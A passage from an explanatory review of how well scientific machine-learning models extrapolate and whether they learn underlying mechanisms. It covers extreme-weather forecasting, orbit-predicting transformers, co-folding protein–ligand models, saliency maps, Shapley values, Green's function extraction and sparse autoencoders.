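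Predicting crystals from a symmetry class left out of training was even easier. A slight stretch can change a cubic crystal's symmetry class while hardly moving its atoms, so the training data still contain crystals very similar to the missing ones. ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for every left-out space group, the narrowest type of symmetry class.

Li and colleagues then used the numbers that describe each material to check whether the test materials fell within the region covered by the training data. In most tests the training data covered them well, but in the tests that went badly, most of the test materials fell outside that region. This method is more informative than a chemical label for finding where the training range ends, though describing the materials with a different set of numbers could put the boundary elsewhere.

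Mislabelled tests also exaggerate the benefits of scale. Suppose a model has an error of 0.10 on each of 90 easy tests and 0.50 on each of 10 hard ones, for an average of 0.14. If more training data halve the error on the easy tests but leave it unchanged on the hard ones, the average falls to 0.095. This looks like a 32 per cent improvement in extrapolation, but the model improved only on tests that don't require it. Li and colleagues found that on the hard tests, more data or longer training helped little and sometimes did harm.

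The larger training sets still lacked the left-out materials, so this result does not count against adding more varied data.

### Possible fixes

If the problem is too few examples of extreme events, simulations could supply more. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on climate simulations that contain more extreme events than the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) propose a way to make such events from real storms. They start with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and use gradient descent to find small changes to the initial weather that make the storm turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure falls more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They produced similar storms from four other hurricanes.

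*NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) takes a related approach, using a high-resolution physics-based model to generate training data. Adding strong storms to the training data improved the forecasts in the FourCastNet experiment, which is a reason to expect such methods to work. But those storms came from ERA5, which combines observations with a model. Purely simulated storms would carry any errors in the simulator into the training data.

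Extreme-value theory replaces missing examples with an assumption about the shape of the tail. For many kinds of data, the chance of exceeding a high threshold u by more than y, given that the value exceeds u at all, is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. Suppose σ is 1.5 degrees and a forecaster wants the chance that a day above the threshold exceeds it by more than 3 degrees. If ξ is close to 0, the answer is about 14 per cent. If ξ is −0.25, it is about 6 per cent. Forecasters have to estimate ξ from a small number of extreme days, so the answer can be quite uncertain.

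Wessel and colleagues corrected the IFS forecasts using a normal distribution, and the corrected forecasts predicted heat records about 40 per cent too often. They suspect that the normal distribution's tail is too heavy for record temperatures. Zhang and colleagues recommend adapting extreme-value methods to AI weather models, but did not test this.

Hybrids of learned and physics-based models have the most evidence behind them. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* finds that they often improve forecasts of extremes considerably, though most of this evidence comes from networks that correct the output of a physics-based model. Other hybrids use the AI model to predict the large-scale weather and a physics-based model to work out the local intensity, which suits the strengths of each. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers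 fed Pangu-Weather's forecasts into a regional physics-based model. This gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when a global physics-based model supplied the large-scale weather. This is a single case, and the review calls for independent tests across more regions and types of event.

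## Do accurate models learn the underlying mechanism?

A model that has learned the law behind its data should predict more accurately outside the training range, because the law still holds there. High accuracy on cases similar to the training data does not show that a model has learned the law, since different rules can give the same predictions on those cases.

Suppose a network has learned from planets on circular orbits. It might simply keep the planet at the same distance from its star and turn it through the same angle as in the last step. Or it might use Newton's laws, which for a short time step Δt amount to

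next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to the star's gravity. On circular orbits both rules are right every time. Now suppose a passing body speeds the planet up by 10 per cent. The planet swings out to about 1.5 times its old distance, and Newton's rule follows it there. The turning rule keeps it at the old distance.

This is another case of underspecification, like the pump example. Researchers can tell such rules apart by changing something that matters under the law, as the passing body does. They can also have the model predict another quantity that follows from the same law, such as the force on the planet, test it on cases unlike its training data, or search its internal values for the quantities in the law.

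### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Newton's law of gravity later explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law:

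1. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the positions at regular intervals.
2. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times lower than that of repeating the last known position.
3. They fine-tuned this network to predict the force on a planet, using the true forces at a small number of points.
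4. They applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces.

The force predictions were poor, even for our solar system. In a larger test, symbolic regression on five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's m₁m₂/r². Three did not contain the distance r, and one of those made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When a simple nearest-neighbour method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

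The network had a harder task than the nearest-neighbour method because a small planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. With Newton's law, one value is enough to calculate the force at other distances. For example, if the force is 8 units at some distance, it is 2 units at twice that distance.

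The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions. The five samples were random selections from the same test set, so if the network's predictions had followed a law, even a wrong one, the search should have found similar formulas for each sample. More likely, no short formula fitted the predictions well, and the search returned a different poor fit each time.

In a more general test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity calculated from the planets' masses, positions and velocities. If the network had organised what it learned around those properties, the copies should have given similar answers for systems with similar properties. They often did not, and they often gave similar answers for very different systems.

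Such models may instead learn only as much about a system as their training requires. One network trained on the board game Othello ranked a legal move first 99.9 per cent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks of this kind to reconstruct the board, the networks often got the board wrong while getting the set of legal moves right. They had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, and this knowledge was still useful for other tasks. After fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer could tell which player had more pieces 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without pretraining.

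### Was the experiment unfair to the network?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way Vafa and colleagues set up the orbit task made Newton's law hard to find. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave the network the bin's label instead of a numerical position. Each label started with a random representation, so before training, nothing in the representations showed which bins were close together.

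Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal values. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A network without an accurate map of the coordinates cannot calculate distances well, let alone forces. In a simpler experiment, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

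They then trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates. Small errors built up quickly, and predicted planets crashed into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely prevented this, and the new networks predicted orbits better than any version with bins. But Newton's law appeared only after they also restricted how many past positions the network could use. The table shows how well a linear probe recovered each quantity.

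| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |

A network given a long history of positions did something like Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse to them and extending it, while a network given only two positions had to compute the acceleration. The networks with longer histories also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have selected one that represented forces less well.

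This reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent gravitational force, and that the bins were partly responsible for the failure in the original experiment. But by limiting the input to two positions, Liu and colleagues supplied part of Newton's law themselves. Their task was also easier because it had a single planet and the star's mass was always the same, so the force depended only on the planet's position. And a probe shows that a quantity is present in the network, but not that the network uses it or could apply it to a new task, as Vafa and colleagues tested.

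Other evidence suggests that transformers can find a physicist's method. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on data from oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The researchers found that it computed the motion with the same mathematical tool a physicist would use. Their evidence included causal tests as well as correlations, so it is stronger than evidence from a probe alone.

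### Drugs that stay in a ruined pocket

Biologists can apply a similar test to co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, which predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. Most drugs are ligands. A ligand usually sits in a pocket whose amino acids attract it, so changing those amino acids should weaken or prevent binding.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four co-folding models by altering proteins or the molecules that bind to them. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all 11 amino acids in contact with ATP in three different ways. In other tests, they kept the protein and replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the binding pocket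 should repel. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how likely the ligand was to stay in place.

| Change | Probability of binding in simulation | What the co-folding models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four placed ATP about right |
| Pocket lined with glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All four left ATP in place |
| Pocket filled with bulky phenylalanine | 0% | Two left ATP fully in the pocket; the others moved it but kept it close |
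| Each amino acid replaced by a very different one | 0% | All four left ATP in the pocket |
| One positive group on the ligand | 0% | Little change in any model |
| Three positive groups on the ligand | 0% | Two moved the ligand partly out; two hardly moved it |

The glycine test is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because ATP also stayed in the pocket 42 per cent of the time in the simulation. The predictions for the other changes are much harder to defend, and several contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but three of the four models also kept a drug-like ligand in place in a protein that was not in that data.

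In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. The model Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first methyl group, which they count as the expected response. But their own simulation still gave an 81 per cent chance of binding at that point, so Chai-1 probably moved it too soon. A second methyl group reduced the chance to 6 per cent, but the model Boltz-1 still placed the glucose close to its original site after all the groups had been added.

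They then altered the pockets of 285 protein–ligand complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. For every type of change, the model kept more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly in the same position. Even among complexes with a confidence score above 80, between 42 and 52 per cent kept the original ligand position.

The models' input may explain part of the problem. Most co-folding models use related proteins and known structures retrieved from databases. A search for a protein with 11 changed amino acids probably returns the same related proteins, so much of the input stays the same. The models also have to place the ligand somewhere, although they could have placed it elsewhere on the protein's surface.

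Few users would change 11 amino acids at once, but models can also be inaccurate when only one changes. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested how well AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predict how much a single amino acid mutation changes a protein's structure. Both had limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations that changed the structure most.

### Complexes unlike the training data

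The Runs N' Poses benchmark tests co-folding models on real complexes instead of altered ones. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 high-quality structures released after September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models they tested. They measured how similar each structure was to its closest training example. To calculate the similarity, they multiplied how much of the pocket the two share by how well the ligands overlap in shape and chemistry. If 80 per cent of the pocket matches and the ligand overlap is 0.5, the similarity is 40 out of 100.

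A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position and its distances to the protein were about right. All four models did much better on complexes similar to their training data. They usually found the right pocket even for less similar complexes, so the main difficulty was predicting how the ligand sits inside it.

Any learner does better on familiar cases, so this trend alone does not show that the models merely remember examples. Two further comparisons make that explanation more plausible:

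- Škrinjar and colleagues copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusted it slightly. On familiar complexes, this placed ligands almost as accurately as AlphaFold 3. The comparison is generous to copying, because they used the correct answer to choose which complex to copy.
- They gave a conventional docking program the protein's true shape. It did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes are not physically harder. In practice nobody knows that shape beforehand, and docking into AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins also worked worse on unfamiliar complexes.

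About 75 per cent of the ligands in the new structures had a similarity above 50, so a test set chosen only for recency is mostly easy. So did 87 per cent of those in PoseBusters, the benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 had beaten docking programs. AlphaFold 3 was accurate on that benchmark, but this is little evidence of how accurate it would be on unfamiliar drugs.

Adding physical rules to Boltz-1 at the prediction stage fixed most overlapping atoms and other physically impossible shapes. But the model did not place ligands correctly any more often, on either familiar or unfamiliar complexes.

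*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* reports more favourable results for a single coronavirus protein. Co-folding models predicted the positions of known ligands better than a docking program did, but the docking program was better at picking out promising molecules to test. The co-folding models sometimes placed the ligand correctly even when they got the protein's shape wrong, which suggests that they do not derive the position from how the ligand fits the protein.

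### Newer systems that claim to generalise

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced a system called IsoDDE that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses. Given just the amino-acid sequence of the protein cereblon, IsoDDE also located a hidden pocket that researchers had only recently found by experiment.

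The company has not disclosed how the system works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi says the results on unfamiliar complexes suggest that the company did "something pretty novel". Diego del Alamo, of the drug company Takeda, points out that nobody outside the company knows how much private data contributed. Škrinjar and colleagues measured similarity against public structures, so a complex that looks unfamiliar by their measure could closely resemble a private one. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is making progress with public data.

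Publicly available systems have not shown a similar jump. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) presents OpenDDE, which matches IsoDDE's reported accuracy on several benchmarks but focuses on how antibodies and other proteins bind to each other. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tests four models on 90 ligands from the least familiar group, with and without its own add-on, SoupFold.

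| Model | Correct | With SoupFold |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | – |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 25.6% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 24.4% |

SoupFold helped the weaker models most, but none of them scored higher than AlphaFold 3. With only 90 ligands, the 95 per cent interval around AlphaFold 3's score extends about nine points either way, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

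IsoDDE's result is the best evidence so far that a co-folding model can generalize well beyond its training examples. It would be more convincing if outside researchers could check the training data and repeat the altered-pocket tests, since a model can get better at unfamiliar complexes and still fail to account for a mutation.

### Weather models that respond as physics predicts

Data-driven weather models have done better on tests of this kind. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) ran four classic experiments from atmospheric science on Pangu-Weather, one of the models that underestimated record-breaking weather in 2020. The experiments started from a steady, averaged atmosphere, which never occurs in real weather, then added local disturbances and tracked how they spread.

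In one experiment, Hakim and Masanam added a constant source of heat in the tropics to the weather model Pangu-Weather. Theory predicts that such heating produces a particular pattern of winds around it, called the Matsuno–Gill response, and large waves that travel towards higher latitudes. Pangu-Weather produced both, although it contains no equations of motion. Hakim and Masanam conclude that it has learned realistic physics, and suggest using it to test ideas quickly before running computationally demanding physics-based models.

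The training data may explain why Pangu-Weather passed while the co-folding models failed. Decades of weather records contain many disturbances spreading through the atmosphere, whereas databases of protein structures mostly show ligands that did bind. The inputs may also matter, because weather models typically receive only one or two recent states of the atmosphere, much like the short histories that led to Newton's law in the orbit experiment. Nobody has tested either explanation by varying the data or the inputs in the same model.

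A model can pass these tests without having learned all the relevant physics. In the experiment that removed the strongest storms from training, the weather model was accurate on ordinary weather but failed on the most intense cyclones.

### Small changes with large effects

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, looked for the opposite problem, in which models react too strongly to tiny changes. They tested models in climate science, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, quantum chromodynamics and wireless communications. In all five fields, small structured changes to the input could destabilise the predictions, even of models that were very accurate under normal conditions. Models failed differently across fields, which suggests that a test designed for one field will not be enough for another.

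The word "structured" matters because random noise rarely has the same effect. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 inputs, half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. Changing each input by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the output by about 1, because most of the changes cancel out. If the inputs with a plus sign all rise by 0.01 and those with a minus sign all fall by 0.01, the output rises by 100. A model can therefore look stable in a test with random noise and still be very sensitive to changes in some directions.

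Sensitivity alone does not show that a model has learned the wrong mechanism. If the true answer were that sum, a change of 100 would be correct. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so small differences should eventually grow into large ones. To tell a fault from a correct response, researchers need to make the same change in a trusted solver or a real experiment and compare the results. Masters and colleagues did this with their simulations of altered pockets.

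### How much mechanism a user needs

Someone who only wants predictions within the training range may not need the mechanism. The ellipse-fitting network is the better choice for forecasting ordinary orbits. But the user needs to know whether a new case is similar to the training data, and common rules of thumb can mislead. Škrinjar and colleagues found that one such rule, which counts a protein as new if less than 40 per cent of its sequence matches any protein in the training data, misses many pairs with the same pocket and the same way of binding.

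The models' own outputs are only partly useful for judging whether a prediction is right. When the four co-folding models each produced 25 candidate positions for a ligand, their top-ranked candidate was usually not much better than one picked at random. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) proposes measuring how closely the 25 candidates agree. This could flag uncertain cases, but a model that fails to account for a mutation might place the ligand in the same wrong position 25 times.

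Design is more demanding, because the model must correctly predict the effects of the kinds of change a designer makes to a molecule or a machine, though it doesn't have to contain the complete law. A chemist could test the model on mutations or ligand changes known to abolish binding. Adding a physical calculation can also help. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026), a review, cites an analysis of 3,766 artificial binding proteins tested in the laboratory. Physics-based scores improved the selection of those that bound, compared with using the structure predictor's confidence alone. Learned models may eventually need less of this help, since Isomorphic Labs reports that IsoDDE can predict binding strength more accurately than physics-based methods.

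Scientists who hope to discover a law need the most from a model. Accurate predictions can point to a regularity worth studying, but these scientists need a rule that also works on new problems, which the orbit network did not provide. Testing a method first on a solved problem is sensible. One of the researchers behind the orbit experiment explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that success on a problem with a known answer gives some reason to trust the method on problems without one. Even then, finding the law inside a network is difficult. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for, and they could search for gravitational force because they already knew Newton's law.

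## Do explanations show what a model relies on?

Most people who use a network in science or engineering want to explain a particular answer rather than find a law inside the network. They want to know which parts of the input led to that answer, such as which pixels made a scan look cancerous or which reading set off an alarm. Software can produce such post-hoc explanations for almost any model. Users still have to find out whether an explanation describes the model correctly, and whether they can learn anything from it about the disease or the machine.

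### How saliency maps and Shapley values work

A saliency map shows how sensitive a model's output is to each pixel. The simplest version computes the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the change in the score f per unit change in pixel xᵢ, and colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. The gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose a score rises with the brightness of a spot until the brightness reaches 1, then stays level. For a spot of brightness 3, the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the spot blank, even though removing the spot would reduce the score to zero. Integrated gradients, a common variant, avoids this by averaging the gradient over a series of images that brighten gradually from black to the real image.

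Shapley values divide the output among the inputs. They come from a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out a team's winnings. The software reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order. With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

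where the sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when it knows only the inputs in S. Suppose a pump alarm gives a risk score of 0 with no readings, 4 with the vibration alone, 0 with the temperature alone and 10 with both.

| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 4 | 6 |
| Temperature first | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 3 |

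With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so software usually works with a sample of them. Leaving inputs out is a harder problem. A network needs a number for every input, so the software has to substitute values for the ones left out, and the choice of values can change the explanation. Model B from the pump example predicts a wear of 0.2t and ignores the vibration v. On the test rig, t always equals 10v. If the average pump has v = 2 and t = 20, the average prediction is 4. A pump with v = 4 and t = 40 gets a prediction of 8, and the method must divide the extra 4 between the two readings.

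- If the software replaces an unknown reading with its average, temperature gets 4 and vibration gets 0. This describes Model B correctly, but the software had to test it on combinations that never occurred on the rig, such as v = 4 with t = 20. Many networks behave arbitrarily on such inputs.
- If the software infers the unknown reading from the known one, every combination is realistic. But each reading now gets 2, so vibration gets half the credit in a model that ignores it.

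Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a dispute over whether COMPAS, a secret commercial formula for predicting reoffending, depends on race. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so an imitation can use race even if the original does not.

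### Testing the explanations

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when those weights are replaced. Maps made from simple gradients did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that gives sharper pictures, hardly did, because they mostly traced the edges in the image. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still be misleading.

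Even a correct map shows only which parts of an image the network uses, not how it uses them. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a flute, and they look essentially the same. Researchers who demonstrate a method usually show only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see this problem.

Shapley values have a similar limit. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that these values can be no better than guessing at some questions about a network, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. For example, two models with one input x could both output 0 at x = 0. The first computes 2x, while the second rises to 6 at x = 1 and then falls, passing through 4 at x = 2. Measured from a baseline of x = 0, the Shapley value of x at x = 2 is 4 in both models. But raising x slightly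 above 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the feature it points to. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, recount how DeGrave and colleagues did this in 2021 with networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The saliency maps highlighted some regions outside the lungs, including the image edges and the small markers that show which side of the body is which. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between positive and negative images, the networks' output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which used different markers. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

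The maps worked well there, because they led the researchers to the markers and the swap confirmed the finding. Checking whether a map overlaps the region an expert would examine, as in the infrared study of prostate tissue, is less informative. If the overlap is poor, either the network ignored the tumour or the map is wrong, and the check cannot show which.

### Interpretable models from the start

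Rudin wants developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes uses and to build models that people can understand directly. What counts as interpretable depends on the field, but such a model might be a short list of rules, or it might be built so that the predicted risk never falls when a certain input rises.

Rudin argues, in part, that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

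This argument works against explanations that imitate the whole model, but it is weaker against partial ones. Swapping markers on the X-rays established a useful fact about the networks without reproducing the rest of their calculations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise argues that approximate explanations can provide insight if users know the explanations' limits. It also cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both simple and exactly faithful is computationally infeasible.

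Rudin also argues on empirical grounds that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and calls the common belief in this trade-off a myth. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most one per cent. Much larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and then trying again. In the end, the most accurate models were simple ones with a few meaningful inputs.

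Rudin claims this mainly for data that already consist of meaningful quantities, and evidence from other fields is mixed. Linear models did about as well as deep ones at predicting the effects of switching genes on, as Rudin would expect. Weather forecasting is a counterexample, because the AIFS is more accurate on average than ECMWF's physics-based model, whose equations meteorologists understand.

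### Trusting a track record

Doctors can't fully explain how they recognise a disease either. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and supports her diagnosis by pointing to the plaques, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her past classifications. These are arguably good reasons to believe her, and Peters thinks an opaque network with an explanation tool could in principle provide the same kind of reasons. The philosopher Juan Durán goes further and holds that a suitable record of reliability can justify belief in a model's output.

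The comparison assumes that the highlighted plaques led to the diagnosis. The sanity checks and the marker swap are meant to test this assumption for a network. The value of a track record also depends on how closely past cases resemble the next one. Weather services check their forecasts against new weather every day, whereas much of the reputation of co-folding models comes from results on complexes similar to their training data.

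Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, thinks that accuracy on held-out data does not meet the standard of proof in most disciplines. But Duede also argues that opacity is often harmless, because scientists can get an idea from a network and then justify it by other means.

Duede's example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a whole number calculated using algebra, but nobody knew how.

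1. They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric quantities. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, so there probably was a relationship.
2. They measured how strongly the loss responded to each quantity, much as a saliency map does for pixels. Three quantities stood out.
3. They combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured how it was related to the signature.
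4. The first conjecture turned out to be false, but they proved an amended version.

If the gradients had pointed to the wrong quantities, the mathematicians would have wasted some time, but the proof would still be valid. Duede contrasts this with protein folding, where scientists treat the network's output as the finding. Opacity matters there because the reasons for the answer lie inside the network. In practice, much depends on how much effort a bad suggestion wastes. A false conjecture wastes little time, but a chemist may spend months making and testing a molecule that a network wrongly recommended.

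### A faithful explanation of an accurate model

Oh and Jin argue that even if a model is highly accurate and an explanation is completely faithful to it, the explanation may not describe the world. Researchers establish accuracy by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither step compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works.

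The X-ray markers were an easy case because the networks failed at other hospitals. Oh and Jin's harder case is how patients lie or stand for the X-ray. Part of this positioning had the same relationship with the diagnosis in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets. If that were true at every hospital, a network that read the position instead of the lungs would pass external validation (testing on data from other places or times) no matter how many hospitals were included. An X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would show which one the network reads, but by assumption no hospital has one. Researchers would have to create one by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the position, or find a ward that positions everyone alike. Either way, they need to know something about the disease or the hospital that they can't learn from the model or its explanation.

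In the last case, the model gives the correct output for every possible input. For example, a triangular stack of pipes has one pipe in the top row, two in the next, and so on. One program counts the pipes in n rows by adding the rows, and another computes n(n + 1)/2. Both always give the same count. A faithful explanation of the second program includes a multiplication and a division, but neither operation corresponds to anything in how a worker built the stack.

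This argument also applies to models with a known structure built in. Researchers can force an interatomic potential to derive its forces from an energy, and a faithful explanation will then show that it does, but they knew that before training. The network can still calculate within each built-in step in ways that have no counterpart in nature.

Oh and Jin's conclusion seems right for claims about mechanism but is less convincing for claims about cause and effect, which they also include under "structure". If a model correctly predicted the outcome of every possible intervention, it would contain most of what an engineer means by causal knowledge, however it did the calculation. Real models are far from this, as the predictions that left drugs in ruined binding pockets showed.

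They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses if other evidence makes those hypotheses worth testing. They build on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that a model can help scientists understand something without resembling it, as long as independent evidence links the two. A network that detects skin cancer in photographs can add to doctors' understanding because they already have good evidence that malignant moles look different from benign ones. Where nobody has such evidence, seeing every weight in the network would not provide it.

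### Extracting a physical law from a network

For one class of problems, researchers can compare the inside of a network with the correct answer. Take a string of length 1 with both ends fixed, under a load f(x) that varies along it. With suitable units, the sag u(x) satisfies

−d²u/dx² = f(x), with u(0) = u(1) = 0

The equation is linear, so the sag under two loads together is the sum of the sags under each one. It is therefore enough to know how the string responds to a unit load at a single point s. This response is the Green's function:

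G(s, x) = (1 − s)x if x < s, and (1 − x)s otherwise

A load at the middle, s = 0.5, makes the string sag by 0.25 there and by 0.125 a quarter of the way along. The sag under any other load is the sum of the responses to the load at every point.

Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2026), in *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, trained models to predict u from f at 22 grid points and then looked for the Green's function in them. The simplest model is a single matrix W that multiplies the list of loads. Each column of W is the model's response to a load at one point, so the Green's function should be visible in the weights. For a deeper network, they entered a load at one point and zeros elsewhere, and recorded the output.

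Queiruga and colleagues found that a model can have almost no error on data like its training data and still contain the wrong Green's function. A string with only two grid points shows why. Suppose a unit load on point 1 makes the two points sag by 2 and 1, and a unit load on point 2 makes them sag by 1 and 2. If the two loads are always equal in the training data, a unit load on both gives sags of 3 and 3. Gradient descent from zero weights then settles on a response of 1.5 and 1.5 to each load separately. This fits every training example but is wrong for any load on one point alone. For a model that consists of a matrix W, they proved that training determines W only for combinations of loads that the training data cover. Elsewhere W keeps its initial values, so adding more examples of the same kind does not correct it.

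They tested this with 25 datasets, each with 10,000 examples and a different family of loads, such as polynomials, sine waves or random zigzags. They trained each type of model on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other 24. The error on unfamiliar loads could be more than a hundred million times the training error. After training on cubic polynomials, the matrix looked roughly like the true Green's function, but its inverse was badly wrong. After training on the zigzags, which can take any value at each grid point, the matrix was correct. Each row of its inverse combined a point with its two neighbours, which is the usual way to approximate a second derivative on a grid, so the inverse showed the differential equation.

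The zigzags also revealed the expected structure in an ordinary neural network and in DeepONet, a neural operator. In the Fourier neural operator, the structure was only faintly visible, and only after training on one of the cosine datasets. Adding the equation to DeepONet's loss did not remove the dependence on the training loads.

A model's estimate can be wrong even when its meaning is clear. Queiruga and colleagues also gave a model the correct equation and had it estimate only the material's stiffness. The estimate was slightly off, even with noise-free data, because the model approximated the second derivative on a grid. More complicated loads increased the error.

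*Data-driven discovery of Green's functions* (2022) describes how to avoid the extraction step by training a network to represent the Green's function itself. The network learns from a system's responses to random loads, which provide the kind of variety the proof requires. Scientists can then examine the learned function for clues about the unknown equation and the system's behavior at the boundaries.

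Both methods depend on linearity. In a nonlinear system, such as the atmosphere, the response to two disturbances is not the sum of the separate responses, so no set of single-point tests fully describes the system. Queiruga and colleagues also already knew the right answer. They see their results as discouraging for anyone who hopes to discover unknown physics this way, because scientists often cannot choose which loads act on a natural system.

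### Inside larger networks

To interpret a large nonlinear network, researchers usually start from its activations, the values its neurons produce for a given input. A single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, but then each neuron responds to more than one concept.

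A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It approximates the list of activations a as a sum of directions dᵢ from a large dictionary, each with a strength zᵢ, and learns the dictionary by minimising

‖a − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each direction and try to name it.

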